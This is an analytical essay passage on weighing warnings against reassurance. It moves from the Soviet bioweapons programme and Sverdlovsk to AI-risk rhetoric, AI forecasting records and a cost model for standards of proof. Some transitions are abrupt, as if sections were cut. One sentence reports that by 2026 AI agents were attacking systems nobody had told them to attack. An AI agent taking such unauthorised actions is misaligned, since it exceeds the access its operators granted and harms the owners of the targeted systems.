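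The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but set up no inspections. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* that at about the same time Soviet leaders decided to build a huge new programme, which would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful in war than the natural strains.

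Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, officially a pharmaceutical agency. Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes in *Biohazard* a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. A plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like a vaccine plant from above, so years of satellite photographs that showed nothing suspicious were very weak evidence that Moscow was keeping its promise.

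Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk on April 2, 1979, because air filters were missing. At least 68 people died. A few people on the base knew the cause at the time, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Some Western experts found the Soviet account plausible, although The Guardian (2001) wrote that they never accepted it. One was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons and had heard the account from Soviet doctors. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he went to the city with a team and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Meselson was an independent expert, but before that visit he had depended on the Soviet government for his evidence.

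Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Irish Times' *Bitter legacy of Soviet Union's germ warfare research* calls his defection the first major breakthrough for Western intelligence on the programme. Pasechnik said that for a long time he had not known his work broke the treaty. Officials treated his account with caution at first because they knew little about him, and the work in Russia continued. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, twenty years after the treaty. Senior Russian officials have since gone back to claiming it was purely defensive, and Zilinskas notes that the official Soviet documents on it are still secret.

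Team B treated a lack of evidence as suspicious. This misled it about submarines but would have given the right answer about germ weapons, so suspicion alone can't distinguish the two cases. Only the germ weapons case had positive evidence, first an outbreak next to a military laboratory and then a witness.

A witness can also lie, as Curveball did about Iraq. He and Pasechnik were both insiders describing secret biological weapons, and caution was sensible in both cases. But the British questioned Pasechnik themselves for years, and other insiders later confirmed what he said. The Americans had hardly met Curveball before the war and relied on reports from German intelligence.

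### Who gains from reassurance?

On September 14, 2026, President Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared the fears to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He also said that he was a sufficient guardrail and that efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

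His own government had been acting as if some dangers were real. In June he had ordered a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them.

He soon changed his position considerably on whether AI was dangerous, but much less on what to do about it. On September 29 he signed the accord on audits with six companies, and in October he announced a task force on AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A government that wants data centres built quickly has a reason to dislike strict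 rules whatever it thinks of the risk.

Other officials have put speed first. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Investors and companies benefit when a threat is played down if the likely response to it is regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in many AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the Senate in May 2023 that the government license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He could oppose that requirement without denying the danger, and he might have had good reasons to change his mind, but his company would have had to wait for the approvals.

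Commentators may have a reputation at stake. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long argued that a system trained only on text could not understand the physical world. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He may be right, but he had a position to defend, as does anyone who has predicted disaster for twenty years.

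Reassurance from an interested party should be treated with as much skepticism as a warning from one. Suppose a source calls a technology safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. If you initially thought there was a 10% chance of danger, the source's reassurance should lower your estimate only to about 8.6%.

### Forecasts that were too low, and warnings that came too early

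The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is one of the clearest tests of AI forecasts. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored at gold-medal level. Hardly any forecasters had thought this likely a few years earlier.

| Who and when | Forecast of ability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters working for the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt, August 2021 | The best AI would score about 13% on MATH, a set of hard problems, by June 2022 | 50% |
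| Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, early 2022 | 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, early 2022 | At least 16% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| Experts in the same tournament | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |

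An event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve, so one result can't prove Christiano's figure wrong. But Yudkowsky had given this result twice the chance that Christiano had, and seven times the chance that the superforecasters had. Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and the superforecasters equally on AI's mathematical progress should now favour Yudkowsky by about seven to one on that subject. The result is much weaker evidence about his warnings of extinction, which depend on many other claims.

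Warnings about what AI would do to the world have often been early:

| Who and when | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, November 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most | No AI catastrophe by November 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | Hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still needed more radiologists in 2021 |
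| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | False information, some of it made with AI, was the most severe global risk of the next two years | Little sign that AI changed the result of any major election in 2024 |
| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks within two to three years | No such attack is publicly known |

These well-known examples aren't a fair sample, since people best remember the forecasts that were spectacularly wrong. Still, they suggest that forecasters have tended to expect AI to pass tests later than it did and to change the world sooner than it did. This may be because hospitals and criminals both need time to turn an ability shown on a test into something they can use. If so, a surprising test result is a poor guide to how soon the harm will arrive.

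A warning that comes too early isn't necessarily false. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were attacking systems that nobody had told them to attack, and some people would count that as the danger Musk warned about, two years late. A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. AI companies added safeguards against biological misuse partly because people like Amodei had raised the alarm. If no attack happens, nobody can tell from that alone how much the safeguards helped, so the person who gave the warning can always claim some credit. To avoid that, people who give warnings should say what they expect to happen if nobody acts, and include something that others can measure either way.

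### A hundred warnings

Suppose a government receives 100 warnings, of which 20 are about real dangers and 80 are not. It has to decide how much evidence to require before it acts. Some real dangers produce little evidence at first, and some false warnings look convincing, so any standard it sets will lead to some mistakes. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that each needless precaution wastes $1 billion and each missed danger costs $10 billion more than acting in time would have.

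| Rule | Real dangers missed | False alarms acted on | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every warning | 0 | 80 | $80 billion |
| Low standard of proof | 2 | 32 | $52 billion |
| High standard of proof | 10 | 5 | $105 billion |
| Believe no warning | 20 | 0 | $200 billion |
| Better evidence | 1 | 4 | $14 billion |

Raising the standard from low to high prevents 27 false alarms but causes the government to miss eight more real dangers. This trades one kind of mistake for the other because the government knows no more about any of the dangers than it did before. Better evidence reduces both kinds by helping the government distinguish real dangers from imaginary ones that used to look the same.

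The cynic who believes no warning does worst here, but that depends on the costs. If a missed danger cost only $1 billion, mistakes would cost $15 billion under the high standard and $34 billion under the low one. The low standard is better once a missed danger costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a false alarm. People who fear extinction and people who fear a surveillance state may therefore want different standards even when they agree on the evidence. The table also leaves out the risk that people who have heard several false alarms may ignore a real warning.

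Satellite photographs gave the agencies better evidence about the missiles that already existed, but much less about what Moscow would build next.

In the example, better evidence saves $38 billion compared with the low standard. The government could spend up to $380 million investigating each warning before the investigations cost more than they saved.
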